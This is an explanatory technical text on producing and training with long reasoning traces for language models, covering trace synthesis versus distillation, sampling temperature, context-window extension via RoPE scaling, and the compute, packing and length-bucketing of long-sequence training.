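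These 1,000 examples guide the solution of new problems. For each new problem, the pipeline retrieves examples with a high score

$$\text{score} = (\text{domain points}) \times \frac{\min(x, y)}{\max(x, y)}$$

where x is the target number of thinking tokens and y is the number o1 used on the example. A match in the main subject area earns 1 point, and each matching subcategory earns 0.2. An example with the same subject area and two matching subcategories has 1.4 domain points. If o1 used 4,000 tokens on it and the target is 8,000, the score is 0.7.

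GPT-4o reads the retrieved outlines, predicts how many steps the new problem needs and writes an outline for it. Without the o1 examples, its outlines went straight from problem to answer, with no checks or alternative approaches. GPT-4o then expands each outline one step at a time, using a prompt that contains the reasoning so far, the current heading and the next one. The joined steps form the trace. GPT-4o compared the final answers with the reference answers, and 76% passed. The resulting Long CoT Collection has 100,000 traces, the longest with about 30 steps and 20,000 tokens.

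The traces are long, but they contain fewer of the usual signs of exploration than DeepSeek-R1's. In the samples that Chae and colleagues examined, the word "wait" appears in 4% of their traces and all of DeepSeek-R1's, while some form of "verify" appears in 27% of theirs and 60% of DeepSeek-R1's. These counts are crude, but the published examples also raise doubts about quality. In one training problem, someone cuts a cube into 96 pieces of different sizes, each between 1/110 and 1/80 of its volume, and the question is how many are larger than 1/100. Any number from 17 to 96 is possible, so the problem has no single answer. The trace relies on the assumption that every volume has the form 1/n for a whole number n. Only 31 such fractions lie in the range, too few for 96 different pieces, and none of the checks in the published excerpt reveals this error.

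A sample from a student trained on the collection has a similar flaw. The problem divides the day into 10 metric hours of 100 metric minutes and asks what a clock would show at 6:36 in the morning. At 6:36, 27.5% of the day has passed, so the clock shows 2:75. The student, based on Llama-3.1-8B, converted the 36 minutes separately, as 36/60 × 100 = 60, and got 2:60. It then repeated the same calculation as verification, declared the result confirmed and gave the wrong answer. This is only one example, but it shows that a student can learn to write verification steps that don't test its answer.

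The number of outline steps controls the length, so the method can produce traces of several lengths without changing the teacher. Chae and colleagues built two more versions of the collection, limited to 50% and 25% of the original budget. On MATH500, students scored 66.6% after training on the full-length version, 60.7% after the half-length version and 57.6% after the shortest. However, at 25%, GPT-4o had to fit too much into each step, which made the reasoning more confusing, so those traces were worse as well as shorter.

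A simpler method, BOLT, leaves out the outlines. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a few complete long solutions in the prompt are enough to make an ordinary instruction-tuned model write its own long traces. The developers fine-tune a model on these traces, then continue training it online with a reward model that favours good final answers. They used the method on models from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

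*K2-V2* describes a way to generate explicit reasoning for questions that have no checkable answer. Its developers wrote prompt templates for more than 100 reasoning behaviours, such as a debate between an attacking and a defending team, or a detective's search for the best explanation. They combined the templates with real user questions and gave the resulting prompts to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and to Qwen3-32B with its thinking mode off. One template asks for an intuitive assessment, then a deliberate analysis that reaches a different conclusion, and then a reconciliation of the two. The output for "How do I have an epic water fight?" was a suggestion to grab some water guns, followed by a numbered plan covering equipment, location, teams and safety.

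The aim is variety in subjects that RL can't easily cover. The drawback is that the prompt dictates the behaviour. The model second-guesses its first idea because the template requires it, whether or not the idea was wrong, and there is no answer key for checking whether the second idea was better. The developers also sampled ordinary long traces for over 250 million mathematics problems and trained on both kinds, so the final scores don't show how much the scripted behaviours contributed.

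Traces can also be generated from recorded actions. Logs of an AI agent at work often contain its commands but not its reasoning, because the companies behind closed models withhold it. *CoT-Factory* (2026) trains a model to read the history up to some point and the agent's next action, then write reasoning that would lead to that action. Student models trained on this reconstructed reasoning completed 26.96% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 28.46% for those trained on the original reasoning. The small gap is encouraging, but the reconstruction has the same weakness as any trace written towards a known answer.

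### Synthesised traces against distilled ones

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, compared the two main sources of long traces as preparation for RL. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 5,000 hard problems with synthesised traces, written to include patterns such as reflection and verification. They fine-tuned another copy on about 50,000 traces distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The scores and average response lengths before RL were:

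| Training data | MATH500 | Tokens | AIME24 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 630 | 3.3% | 2,202 |
| Synthesised, 5,000 | 19.7% | 1,151 | 6.7% | 2,254 |
| Distilled, 50,000 | 82.9% | 5,078 | 33.3% | 15,507 |

The synthesised traces nearly doubled the response length on MATH500 and cut accuracy by more than half. The rise on AIME24 amounts to one more problem out of 30. Accuracy also fell on two larger collections of competition problems, from 19.0% to 5.8% on the first and from 17.3% to 10.2% on the second. The distilled traces raised it to 38.4% and 49.5%, respectively.

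RL then improved both models. The model trained on synthesised traces began with short responses, which grew steadily longer as its accuracy rose. The model trained on distilled traces began with long responses, whose length fluctuated and sometimes fell during training. It reached better results sooner, and the first model needed more training steps to reach comparable results.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the simple strategies used to synthesise the traces, which don't capture how a strong reasoning model works through a problem. That is plausible, but one set was ten times larger than the other and used different problems, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each factor mattered. However, quantity alone can't explain why training on the small set made the model so much worse at MATH500, since five thousand good examples should not have that effect.

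Chae and colleagues got a more favourable result with RL on a model of 0.5 billion parameters. RL raised its score by 13.3 points on MATH500 and 11.5 on GPQA when it started from their synthesised traces, compared with 5.4 and 5.6 points when it started from the untrained base model. They compared synthesised traces with no traces, whereas Chen and colleagues compared them with distilled ones, so both results can be right. Synthesised traces may be a useful start for builders who can't or don't want to copy a reasoning model, but the evidence favours distillation where it is possible.

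### Getting short traces

An ordinary instruction-tuned model, or a reasoning model with its thinking turned off, writes short traces by default, but getting correct ones for hard problems is difficult. Before any fine-tuning on long traces, Qwen2.5-7B solved nearly half of MATH500 with 630 tokens per response, but its AIME24 score was equivalent to solving one problem out of 30.

A strong reasoning model in low-effort mode does better, and the same model can also write the long traces. Its yield on the Nemotron-Math forum problems is only 28%, but it had already failed to solve those problems reliably.

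Builders can also sample several solutions from a reasoning model and keep the shortest correct one. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) uses this selection for fine-tuning before RL with a length penalty. How much it saves depends on how widely the lengths vary. If the correct solutions to a problem are spread evenly between lengths a and b, the expected length of the shortest of m is

$$a + \frac{b - a}{m + 1}$$

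If the lengths of correct solutions are spread evenly between 4,000 and 12,000 tokens, a single solution averages 8,000 tokens, the shortest of four averages 5,600, and the shortest of eight averages about 4,900. Each additional sample shortens the result less, and the result never falls below 4,000 tokens, the length of the model's shortest solutions. The method produces a concise version of a long trace, often with some checking still in it, and rarely produces a direct solution of a few hundred tokens.

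Selecting the shortest correct solution also shortens traces more for easy problems than for hard ones. If a problem has eight correct solutions, the builder can choose among them, but if a hard problem has only one, the builder has to use it, however long it is. This unevenness may be what a builder wants, since extra reasoning is least useful on easy problems. Rewriting a long trace into a shorter one does not depend on the number of correct samples, but it risks deleting a step that mattered.

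### Temperature and the fit between teacher and student

A teacher can solve the same problem in many ways, and the sampling temperature T controls how varied the sampled solutions are. If the model gives token i a probability of pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 changes them to 0.91 and 0.09, so the less likely token appears less than half as often. A long trace contains thousands of such choices, so even a modest reduction in temperature makes unusual lines of reasoning much rarer.

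Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, tested how this affects the student. They sampled mathematics solutions from gpt-oss-120b at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0 and used them to fine-tune a student with 4 billion parameters:

| Training traces | AIME24 | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 at 0.6 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| 50,000 at 1.0 | 83.1 | 76.1 |
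| 100,000 at 1.0 | 83.1 | 78.9 |
| 50,000 at 0.6, then 50,000 at 1.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |

Training loss fell faster and further on the low-temperature traces, but the student did better after training on the high-temperature ones, so a low loss was a poor guide to the final result. Low temperatures also made gpt-oss-120b repeat itself more, and students can learn to do the same, so Yan and colleagues filtered repetitive traces out of their final training set.

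The best results came from training on low-temperature traces first and high-temperature ones second. Yan and colleagues suggest that the student first learns the teacher's common patterns and can then handle the rarer ones. At equal data size, this schedule raised scores by 2.1 points on AIME24 and 2.4 on AIME25, less than one problem is worth on either test. In a smaller experiment that mixed mathematics, code and science, also at equal data size, it raised scores by 1.7 points on AIME25 and 1.0 on GPQA Diamond but didn't improve them on code. The comparisons don't include a shuffled mixture of the two temperatures, so the benefit may come from having both kinds of trace and not from their order.

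Temperature affects which solutions the teacher writes, but some of them suit a given student better than others. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 5% and the student gives it 60%. The student should lower its probability to match the teacher, but if the token appears in the sampled trace, SFT raises that probability further. This would even out over many traces for the same problem, because the token would appear only 5% of the time, but it may not even out with one or a few traces per problem.

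Yan and colleagues therefore prefer traces with many sentences that are likely under the teacher and unlikely under the untrained student, because raising the student's probabilities in those sentences moves it towards the teacher. They score each sentence by the geometric mean of its token probabilities under each model. With 50,000 traces at temperature 1.0, this selection raised the AIME24 score from 83.1 to 85.0 and the AIME25 score from 76.1 to 79.2. The AIME25 gain was about as large as the gain from doubling the data. The method needs only the probabilities of the tokens that the teacher wrote, so it works even when the two models divide text into different tokens.

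This seems to contradict the rule of Jin and colleagues, who choose the teacher whose opening tokens the student already predicts best. But they choose between teachers, while Yan and colleagues choose between responses from one teacher. The best training data might come from a teacher whose style is familiar to the student and still contain steps the student would not have taken, but neither experiment tests that combination.

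The last mismatch is that the student always continues the teacher's text during SFT but must continue its own in use. When Yan and colleagues had a trained student solve its training problems again, many of its responses were more than 1.5 times as long as the teacher's, especially where the teacher's trace was long. They cut these responses at a random point and had the teacher finish them, producing traces that begin with the student's reasoning and end with the teacher's. Training on 7,700 of these joint traces left the AIME24 score at 83.3 and raised the AIME25 score from 74.2 to 74.8. When the loss covered only the teacher's part, the scores fell to 80.8 and 72.3. The full recipe used 105,000 low-temperature traces, 330,000 high-temperature traces and 12,700 joint traces. The joint traces added between 0.3 and 0.9 points on each of five tests.

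## Why long traces call for a longer context window

One reason to extend a model's context window before training it on long traces is that the whole trace has to fit. Another is that late steps in a trace depend on early ones, so the model must also be able to use distant text. Some researchers claim that a longer context improves reasoning even on short problems, but the evidence is weak.

### Fitting the whole trace

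When the window cuts a trace off, the training loss covers thousands of tokens of exploration but no conclusion, so the student practises starting solutions without finishing them. Builders can drop over-long traces instead, but like any token cap, this mostly removes solutions to hard problems. A 16K limit would exclude DeepSeek-R1's typical solution to the hardest contest problems, at over 18,000 tokens. (Trimming traces to fit and lengthening the window in stages are two other options.)

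How much a limit removes depends on the dataset. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking*, compared three public ones. Most traces in NuminaMath-CoT, an older set, have fewer than 1,000 tokens. In OpenR1-Math-220K and DeepMath-103K, which both contain DeepSeek-R1's solutions, many have more than 4,000 and some have more than 10,000. *Nemotron-Math* has exact counts for its solutions to problems from Math Stack Exchange and MathOverflow:

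| Trace length, tokens | Traces | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16K | 5,022,000 | 93.4% |
| 16K to 32K | 254,000 | 4.7% |
| 32K to 64K | 82,000 | 1.5% |
| 64K or more | 20,000 | 0.4% |

A 32K window would hold about 98% of these traces. The counts combine all three effort levels, but even among the high-effort traces, fewer than 5% can be longer than 32K tokens. A 128K window is needed only for a very small part of the data, though that part is probably difficult.

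Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, varied the training window directly. They mid-trained Granite-4 Micro, an IBM model with 3 billion parameters, on one mixture of mathematics, code and science with three different windows and a similar number of tokens:

| Window | MATH500 | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 79.4 | 27.2 | 22.3 | 34.3 |
| 16K | 82.5 | 31.8 | 25.3 | 38.9 |
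| 32K | 82.7 | 31.0 | 21.9 | 39.9 |

Extending the context window from 8K to 16K raised scores on all four tests. Extending it to 32K added little, which fits a dataset where few traces are longer than 16K. However, the paper also reports a second set of scores for what appears to be the same 8K model. The general-knowledge scores are the same in both sets, but the second set's scores of 23.6 on AIME24 and 25.9 on GPQA Diamond differ from the first by 3.6 and 8.4 points. These differences are about as large as the gains from a longer window, so the result is only suggestive.

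Length limits also matter when the student generates its own traces. In the RL experiments in *The Markovian Thinker* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2025), a solution that ran past the limit earned no reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with an 8K limit scored 5.5 points below the best run with a 24K limit.

But a higher limit doesn't always let the model finish. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tests whether cut-offs explained why a small model's accuracy fell when its responses became very long. Raising the limit from 32K to 64K tokens hardly changed the share of unfinished responses, since most of those that passed 32K also passed 64K. The model had probably stopped making progress on them long before.

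### Using distant text

A model's effective context length is the length up to which it still uses earlier text reliably, and this is often shorter than the advertised length. The needle-in-a-haystack test, a common way to measure it, hides a fact in a long text and checks whether the model can retrieve it. Yang and colleagues ran this test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that accepts 32K tokens, and it often missed the fact even in texts well below that length. *ATLAS* (2026), a broader benchmark, tests 26 models on inputs of 8K to 1 million tokens. Most of the models got steadily worse as inputs grew to 128K, and some dropped sharply beyond that.

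Other text in the context window can also change how a model reasons about the same problem. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens when the problem came with a long additional input or as one part of a larger task. Four strong models lost between 9% and 15% of their accuracy on olympiad-level mathematics. The extra text was supplied from outside, so a model's own earlier reasoning may not have the same effect.

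One cause of the gap between stated and effective length is how models represent position. Most open models use rotary position embedding (RoPE). To decide how much an earlier token matters to the current one, an attention head compares two vectors, one for each token. RoPE first rotates each vector by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. It treats a vector of d numbers as d/2 pairs, and pair i turns with each token by an angle of

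$$\theta^{-2i/d}, \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, \tfrac{d}{2} - 1$$

The first pairs turn quickly and the last pairs very slowly. The constant θ, called RoPE theta, sets how slowly the last pairs turn. If two tokens are further apart than any in training, the last pairs reach angles that training didn't cover, and the comparison becomes unreliable.

Raising θ slows the rotation. Multiplying θ by 16 makes the middle pair, where 2i/d = 1/2, turn four times more slowly, so two tokens 32K apart differ by the same angle as two tokens 8K apart did before. The change takes no training, but it alters the angles the model learned for shorter distances, so raising θ too far does harm. According to *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026), methods that extend the context without further training generally start to fail beyond four times the training length.

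Yang and colleagues multiplied θ by factors from 1 to 64 in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with an 8K context. The model's effective length rose from 9K tokens to 32K at a factor of 16, then fell to 21K at 32 and 17K at 64. The peak matches the four-times rule, although the needle test only included texts of up to 32K tokens.

Yang and colleagues cite failed solutions by reasoning models as evidence on whether traces need this range. Some repeat one phrase until they hit the length limit. In others, the model misstates the problem late in the trace. In one example, the task is to count the values that 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 + 1 can take when parentheses are inserted, but the failed solution starts evaluating expressions with a second "+ 1". Yang and colleagues also found that wrong answers are much longer than right ones, often over 10,000 tokens.

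Hard problems need longer solutions and also produce more errors, which could explain why wrong answers are longer. *SEER* (2025) controls for this by comparing attempts at a single programming problem. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the median failed attempt was still longer than the median successful one, but by only 14% (9,489 tokens versus 8,296). It is unclear whether the extra length causes the failures. The model may fail because it loses track of distant text, it may write more because it is already lost, or it may overthink a solution it had right.

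The number of dependent steps doesn't seem to be the main difficulty. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of simple "if A then B" rules over random symbols, and most could still follow them at 128 steps. The weakest small reasoning model at that length, a distilled Llama with 8 billion parameters, was right 70% of the time. A 128-step chain probably takes only a few thousand tokens, though, so it tests the number of steps more than the distance between them.

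A more direct test is to delete old reasoning and see whether accuracy drops. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a model see only the prompt and its most recent tokens. They argue that a finished step rarely matters again. In ((42 + 84) × 4) − 5, for instance, only the sum is needed once the addition is done. With 4,096 recent tokens in view, a 1.7-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy on mathematics without retraining. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, however, it needed at least 16,384, probably because it would begin a function, write thousands of tokens of comments, and then return to code it could no longer see.

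Aghajohari and colleagues built this forgetting into RL. Their model reasons in chunks of 8K tokens. At the end of each chunk, they delete everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of the trace and the last 4K, and the model continues from what remains. Five chunks give 8K + 4 × 4K = 24K tokens of reasoning, but the model never has more than about 8K in context at once. This model matched or beat one trained with an ordinary 24K window on three mathematics contests. When allowed to reason for longer, it solved some AIME25 problems only after as many as 140K tokens.

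This is a serious objection to the case for long windows, since it means a model can write a trace longer than its context window, but it has limits. The larger gpt-oss-120b needed 16K chunks to come close to its normal accuracy without retraining, and crosswords were harder because deleting text also deletes words already found. The 1.5-billion-parameter model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's long traces before this training began, so it may still have needed whole traces to learn how to reason in short chunks.

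### The RoPE experiment

To test whether context affects learning, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned each of their rescaled LLaMA3 models on two sets of traces from OpenR1-Math-220K. One set had 20,000 correct traces of up to 8K tokens and the other had 20,000 of 8K to 16K. They sampled five answers per question on MATH500, on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The scores are percentages:

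| θ factor | Effective length | MATH500, short / long traces | AIME, short / long | GSM8K, short / long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9K | 50.7 / 58.9 | 2.7 / 3.1 | 84.8 / 84.6 |
| 4 | 21K | 52.8 / 61.2 | 3.8 / 5.1 | 85.6 / 85.9 |
| 8 | 29K | 53.1 / 62.2 | 2.9 / 6.9 | 85.9 / 85.8 |
| 16 | 32K | 54.4 / 64.3 | 4.7 / 6.2 | 85.6 / 86.4 |
| 32 | 21K | 53.8 / 62.0 | 3.6 / 7.1 | 85.4 / 86.1 |
| 64 | 17K | 53.3 / 62.4 | 3.1 / 4.7 | 85.6 / 85.3 |

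Averaged over the two training sets, the factor of 16 did best on all three tests and also gave the longest effective length. The match is striking, but most of the differences in score are small. MATH500 has a sampling error of about two points, so only the original model's score clearly differs from the rest. On AIME, the score rose from 3.1% to 6.2%, or from 14 to 28 correct answers in 450 attempts.

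The original model is also the only one of the six whose effective length is shorter than the longest training traces. Fine-tuning on 16K-token traces pushed it well outside the range its position encoding could handle. The experiment therefore mostly supports the argument that training traces should fit within the model's effective length.

The response lengths support the same conclusion. Among the models fine-tuned on short traces, the average MATH500 response fell from 12,991 tokens with the original encoding to 8,782 at a factor of 16. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of correct answers, which tend to be shorter, but that explains only about 700 tokens of the 4,200-token drop. Most of it came from wrong answers, which shrank from an average of 23,145 tokens to 14,921, while correct ones grew from 3,189 to 3,906. The original model seems to have kept generating text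 well past the length it could handle, and the rescaled one could finish some longer solutions.

Yang and colleagues recommend extending a model's context before fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. They tried this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with a 4K context. They first multiplied θ by 16, then averaged the weights with those of a Qwen model that has a 1-million-token context, giving the second model a weight of 30%. After the same two kinds of fine-tuning, the scores were:

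| Starting model | MATH500, short / long traces | AIME, short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.3 / 83.8 | 16.2 / 13.8 |
| θ × 16 | 87.7 / 88.7 | 25.8 / 27.6 |
| θ × 16, then merged | 88.3 / 89.1 | 26.7 / 29.3 |

Across both training sets, the full recipe raised the MATH500 average from 85.04% to 88.70% and the AIME average from 15.00% to 28.00%. Rescaling θ accounts for nearly all of the gain. The merge added 0.5 points on MATH500 and 1.3 on AIME, but these gains may be unrelated to context because the merge also brought in another model's general abilities.

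On both tests, the original 4K model did worse when trained on long traces than on short ones, but long traces did better once the model had a longer context window. This is the best evidence in the paper that long traces need a long enough window. A builder who tried long traces only on the 4K model would have concluded that they were bad training data.

### Gains on short inputs

Yang and colleagues go further and argue that long-context ability is a foundation for reasoning in general, even on short inputs. Much of their evidence can't settle this, because models often give long answers to short questions. MATH500 questions are a few lines long, yet their LLaMA3 student models wrote around 9,000 tokens or more per response.

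GSM8K is a better test of whether rescaling helps truly short reasoning. After fine-tuning on short traces, responses averaged about 2,000 tokens, which fits comfortably in the original model's effective length. Rescaling by a factor of 16 raised the score by 0.8 points with short traces and 1.7 points with long traces, where responses were about twice as long. With roughly 1,300 problems in the test, either gain could be partly noise. Any benefit for truly short reasoning looks small here.

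Other results in the paper are more favourable. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the LLaMA3 model's score after fine-tuning rose from 71.1% to 74.3% with a factor of 16. With training data from science and code, it gained 4.7 points on GPQA and 6.9 on LiveCodeBench. Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, improved by 1.3 points on MATH500 and 2.6 on AIME. The effect therefore isn't limited to one model or subject, but without response lengths we can't tell whether the models reasoned better or had more room to reason.

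The experiment also doesn't match the claim, because the rescaled models had no long-context training before fine-tuning. Only θ changed, and the change at first made them worse. With a factor of 16, LLaMA3's GSM8K score before fine-tuning fell from 78.1% to 70.4%. Yang and colleagues did test a model with long-context training, a 1-million-token model that they merged with its 32K counterpart in different proportions. The best mixtures gained about one point on MATH500 and AIME, but the unmixed 1-million-token model did worse than the 32K model on both.

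The paper's opening comparison is even weaker evidence for a longer context window. Four public reasoning models with a 32K context average 43.28% on AIME, and four with a 128K context average 49.45%. All eight derive from the same Qwen family, but their training data and methods differ, and scores in the 128K group range from 14.67% to 74.67%. Without its best model, OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, the 128K group would average 41.0%, which is lower than the 32K group's average.

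Studies of long inputs have mixed results. In *When Long Helps Short* (2025), Zheng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one long-context Llama model on each of five datasets. The models trained on the three long-input datasets averaged 57.8 to 58.3 on nine short tasks, compared with 53.4 and 57.5 for those trained on the two short-input datasets. The gap to the better short-input dataset is under a point, and the datasets differ in content as well as length. Zheng and colleagues note that continued pretraining on long text usually harms performance on short tasks. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) finds that as Qwen2.5-7B's context grew from 4K to 32K, its retrieval improved but its reasoning over long texts barely did.

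RL on long documents has similarly uneven results. *LoongRL* (2025) reports preserving mathematical ability but not improving it, while *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) claims benefits beyond long-context tests.

Longer training sequences don't fully explain the gains by themselves. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning*, training on traces that record the outcome of each attempt improved results by 3.66 points over training on ordinary traces. Replacing every token of those outcomes with a meaningless token, which kept the length the same, reduced the gain to 1.69 points.

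No direct replication of the RoPE experiment seems to have appeared in 2026. The closest test is by Runwal and colleagues, who report one result in favor of a longer context window and one against. In the favorable one, they applied the same mid-training to Granite-4 Micro checkpoints from before and after its developers extended its context. The later checkpoint reached 23.6% on AIME24 and 77.4% on MATH500, compared with 10.0% and 61.7% for the earlier one. But the later checkpoint had also received more training, and Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that it may simply have been a better model.

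Runwal and colleagues also experimented with an 8-billion-parameter Granite model. Mid-training with an 8K window cut its score on RULER, a long-context test, from 59.1 to 6.5 at 128K tokens. A short phase of long-context training brought the score back up to between 36 and 38, depending on which weights they trained. The average mathematics score changed little, from 45.0 to 45.4 in one version and 42.6 in the other. AIME24 rose by three to four points, but MATH500, where solutions are usually shorter, fell from about 74% to 67% or 62%. If the training had improved reasoning in general, both should have risen. The order of training may matter, however, since Runwal and colleagues restored the long context after teaching the model to reason, while Yang and colleagues recommend extending it first.

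## How training on long traces is scheduled and what it costs

Training on a token takes more compute in a long sequence than in a short one, whether a developer extends the context window before or after teaching the model to reason. Developers therefore train mostly on short sequences and use long windows for a small share of the tokens.

### Compute, memory and splitting a sequence

The usual estimate of training compute has two terms, which *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers* (2026) gives as

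$$C = 6ND + 12\,n\,d\,L\,D$$

Here N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, D is the number of training tokens, n is the number of layers, d is the width of the model (the length of the vector that represents each token) and L is the sequence length. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, plus twice as many operations in the backward pass. The second term covers attention, the comparison between tokens. It grows with L, while the first term doesn't depend on L.

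The formula charges every token for L comparisons. But a language model only looks back, so the average token has L/2 others to compare with, as *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) also assumes. Software that skips the unused half lowers the 12 to 6. For the 70-billion-parameter model in *K2-V2*, which has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, this gives:

| Operations per token, in billions | 16K sequence | 128K sequence |
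|---|---|---|
| Parameters, 6N | 420 | 420 |
| Attention, 6ndL | 64 | 515 |
| Total | 484 | 935 |

Training on a 128K-token sequence takes nearly twice as much compute per token as training on a 16K-token one. The longer sequence also has eight times as many tokens, so it takes about 15 times the compute in total. Attention accounts for more than half of the compute once sequences exceed about 107K tokens.

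Smaller models reach that point at much shorter sequence lengths, because a layer's parameters grow in proportion to the square of its width d, while its attention compute grows only in proportion to d. *Skrull* (2025) puts the point at around 4K tokens for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Mixture-of-experts models also reach it early, since they use only some of their parameters for each token. Zyphra's reasoning model ZAYA1-8B, for example, uses 0.76 billion of its 8.4 billion parameters per token. With ordinary attention, a 128K sequence would need about 64 billion operations per token for attention and under 5 billion for the parameters. ZAYA1-8B instead computes attention on compressed vectors, which *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) calls instrumental in making so much long-context training feasible.

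Measured times fit the estimate fairly well. In *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), a training step of 4 million tokens on 512 GPUs took 5.1 seconds with 8K sequences and 7.0 seconds with 64K sequences. The time spent on standard attention grew 15.3-fold when sequence length increased 16-fold, from 64K to 1 million. In the single-chip training described in *MegaTrain* (2026), a step took 236 seconds with one 256K sequence and 871 seconds with one 512K sequence, 3.7 times as long for twice the tokens.

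Memory also limits training on long traces. The forward pass stores intermediate results, called activations, for the backward pass, and the memory they need grows in proportion to sequence length. Even if the K2-V2 system stored only the vector that enters each layer, at two bytes per number, and recomputed everything else, each token would need 1.3 MB. A 16K sequence would then need 21 GB and a 128K sequence 172 GB. The larger figure exceeds the 141 GB on one of the H200 chips that K2-V2's developers used, even before counting the model's weights.

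The solution is context parallelism, which gives each chip one stretch of the sequence. Most of the computation handles tokens separately and needs no communication between chips, but attention does, because each token attends to earlier tokens that may be on other chips. K2-V2's developers did not split sequences at lengths up to 64K tokens, then split each one over two chips at 128K and eight at 512K. They also split the weight matrices eight ways throughout. Communication becomes harder to handle efficiently at extreme lengths. At 1 million tokens, *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* splits each sequence over 128 GPUs, so the data has to cross slower network links, and the system can rarely overlap the transfer with useful computation.

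### Packing traces into a window

Most traces are much shorter than the longest ones. If a trainer padded a 6,000-token trace to fill a 128K window, more than 95% of the tokens would be padding. Packing avoids this by putting several traces into one window.

The crudest way to pack traces into fixed-length training windows is to join them end to end and cut the result at regular intervals. With a 16K window and traces of 10K, 7K, 6K, 5K and 4K tokens, in that order, the first cut falls 6K tokens into the second trace, so the next window opens with the last 1K tokens of a solution whose question is missing. Best-fit packing goes from the longest trace to the shortest and puts each one into the fullest window that still has room for it. Here, the 10K and 6K traces share one window, the other three fill a second, and no trace is cut.

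Washbourne and colleagues packed their 131K fine-tuning windows this way because models had begun to hallucinate after training on the cut-off ends of packed sequences. K2-V2's developers used a version that packs during training, starting with their 64K stage. In their tests, it lowered the loss for the same model and data but added a little padding.

Software can also block attention between traces that share a window. L in the formula is then the length of each trace, and a 128K window full of 8K traces needs no more attention compute than sixteen 8K windows. The 128K window still takes a lot of computing resources to run, because the system must be able to handle a single trace that fills it.

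### Training in buckets by length

*Nemotron-Math* avoided using the settings needed for its longest traces on every training step. It sorted the traces into buckets by length and fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B on each bucket in turn, with windows of 16K, 32K, 64K and finally 128K tokens. Each sequence ran across two chips in the first stage, four in the second and eight in the last two. A step on the 16K bucket took about 18 seconds with that bucket's own settings and about 25 seconds with the 128K settings.

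| Stage | Training time | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 117,248 | 46% |
| 32K | 58,988 | 23% |
| 64K | 56,801 | 22% |
| 128K | 22,197 | 9% |
| All four stages | 255,234 | 100% |
| Everything at 128K | 559,802 | |

Training was 2.2 times faster. The paper gives no unit for the training times, but if they are in seconds, training took three days instead of six and a half.

The difference between 18 and 25 seconds explains only part of this, because the 64K and 128K stages already use the full-length settings. If the first two stages had both run 39% slower, the total would have been about 324,000, still far below 560,000. The paper does not explain the rest. One plausible cause is uneven work. A window with one 100K-token trace needs far more attention compute than a window of short traces, and chips that finish early wait for the others. Sorting traces by length would reduce that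 waiting.

The savings cost some accuracy. These are the pass@1 scores after bucketed training and after training on everything at 128K:

| Effort | AIME24, bucketed / full | AIME25, bucketed / full | HMMT 2024–25, bucketed / full |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 86.7 / 88.1 | 84.2 / 84.8 | 68.8 / 71.4 |
| High, Python | 93.5 / 94.7 | 95.8 / 96.0 | 78.3 / 80.8 |
| Medium | 72.9 / 76.5 | 64.0 / 67.7 | 52.2 / 55.1 |
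| Medium, Python | 83.5 / 83.3 | 81.0 / 86.7 | 70.8 / 73.5 |
| Low | 52.1 / 50.6 | 40.4 / 44.4 | 32.3 / 32.3 |
| Low, Python | 69.0 / 66.5 | 60.2 / 64.6 | 57.2 / 59.1 |

The paper describes the losses as 1% to 3%. The mean gap of 1.8 points fits that range, but five of the 18 gaps exceed 3 points, the largest being 5.6 points for medium effort with Python on AIME25. Bucketed training did slightly better in four of the comparisons, three of them on AIME24, so some of the variation is noise, but full-length training did better in the other 14. The average loss was 1.4 points at high effort and 3.1 at medium effort, so a builder who only wants long traces loses less than one who wants all three modes.

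Bucketing also affected the effort modes. Low- and medium-effort solutions rarely approach 128K tokens, so the last bucket was almost entirely high-effort traces. When the team trained on those alone in the final stage, the student's low- and medium-effort responses grew longer until the three modes were hard to tell apart. Accuracy sometimes rose as a result, so anyone who looked only at scores could miss the problem. The team corrected it by adding a small proportion of low- and medium-effort traces to the last stage, though the paper doesn't give the proportion.

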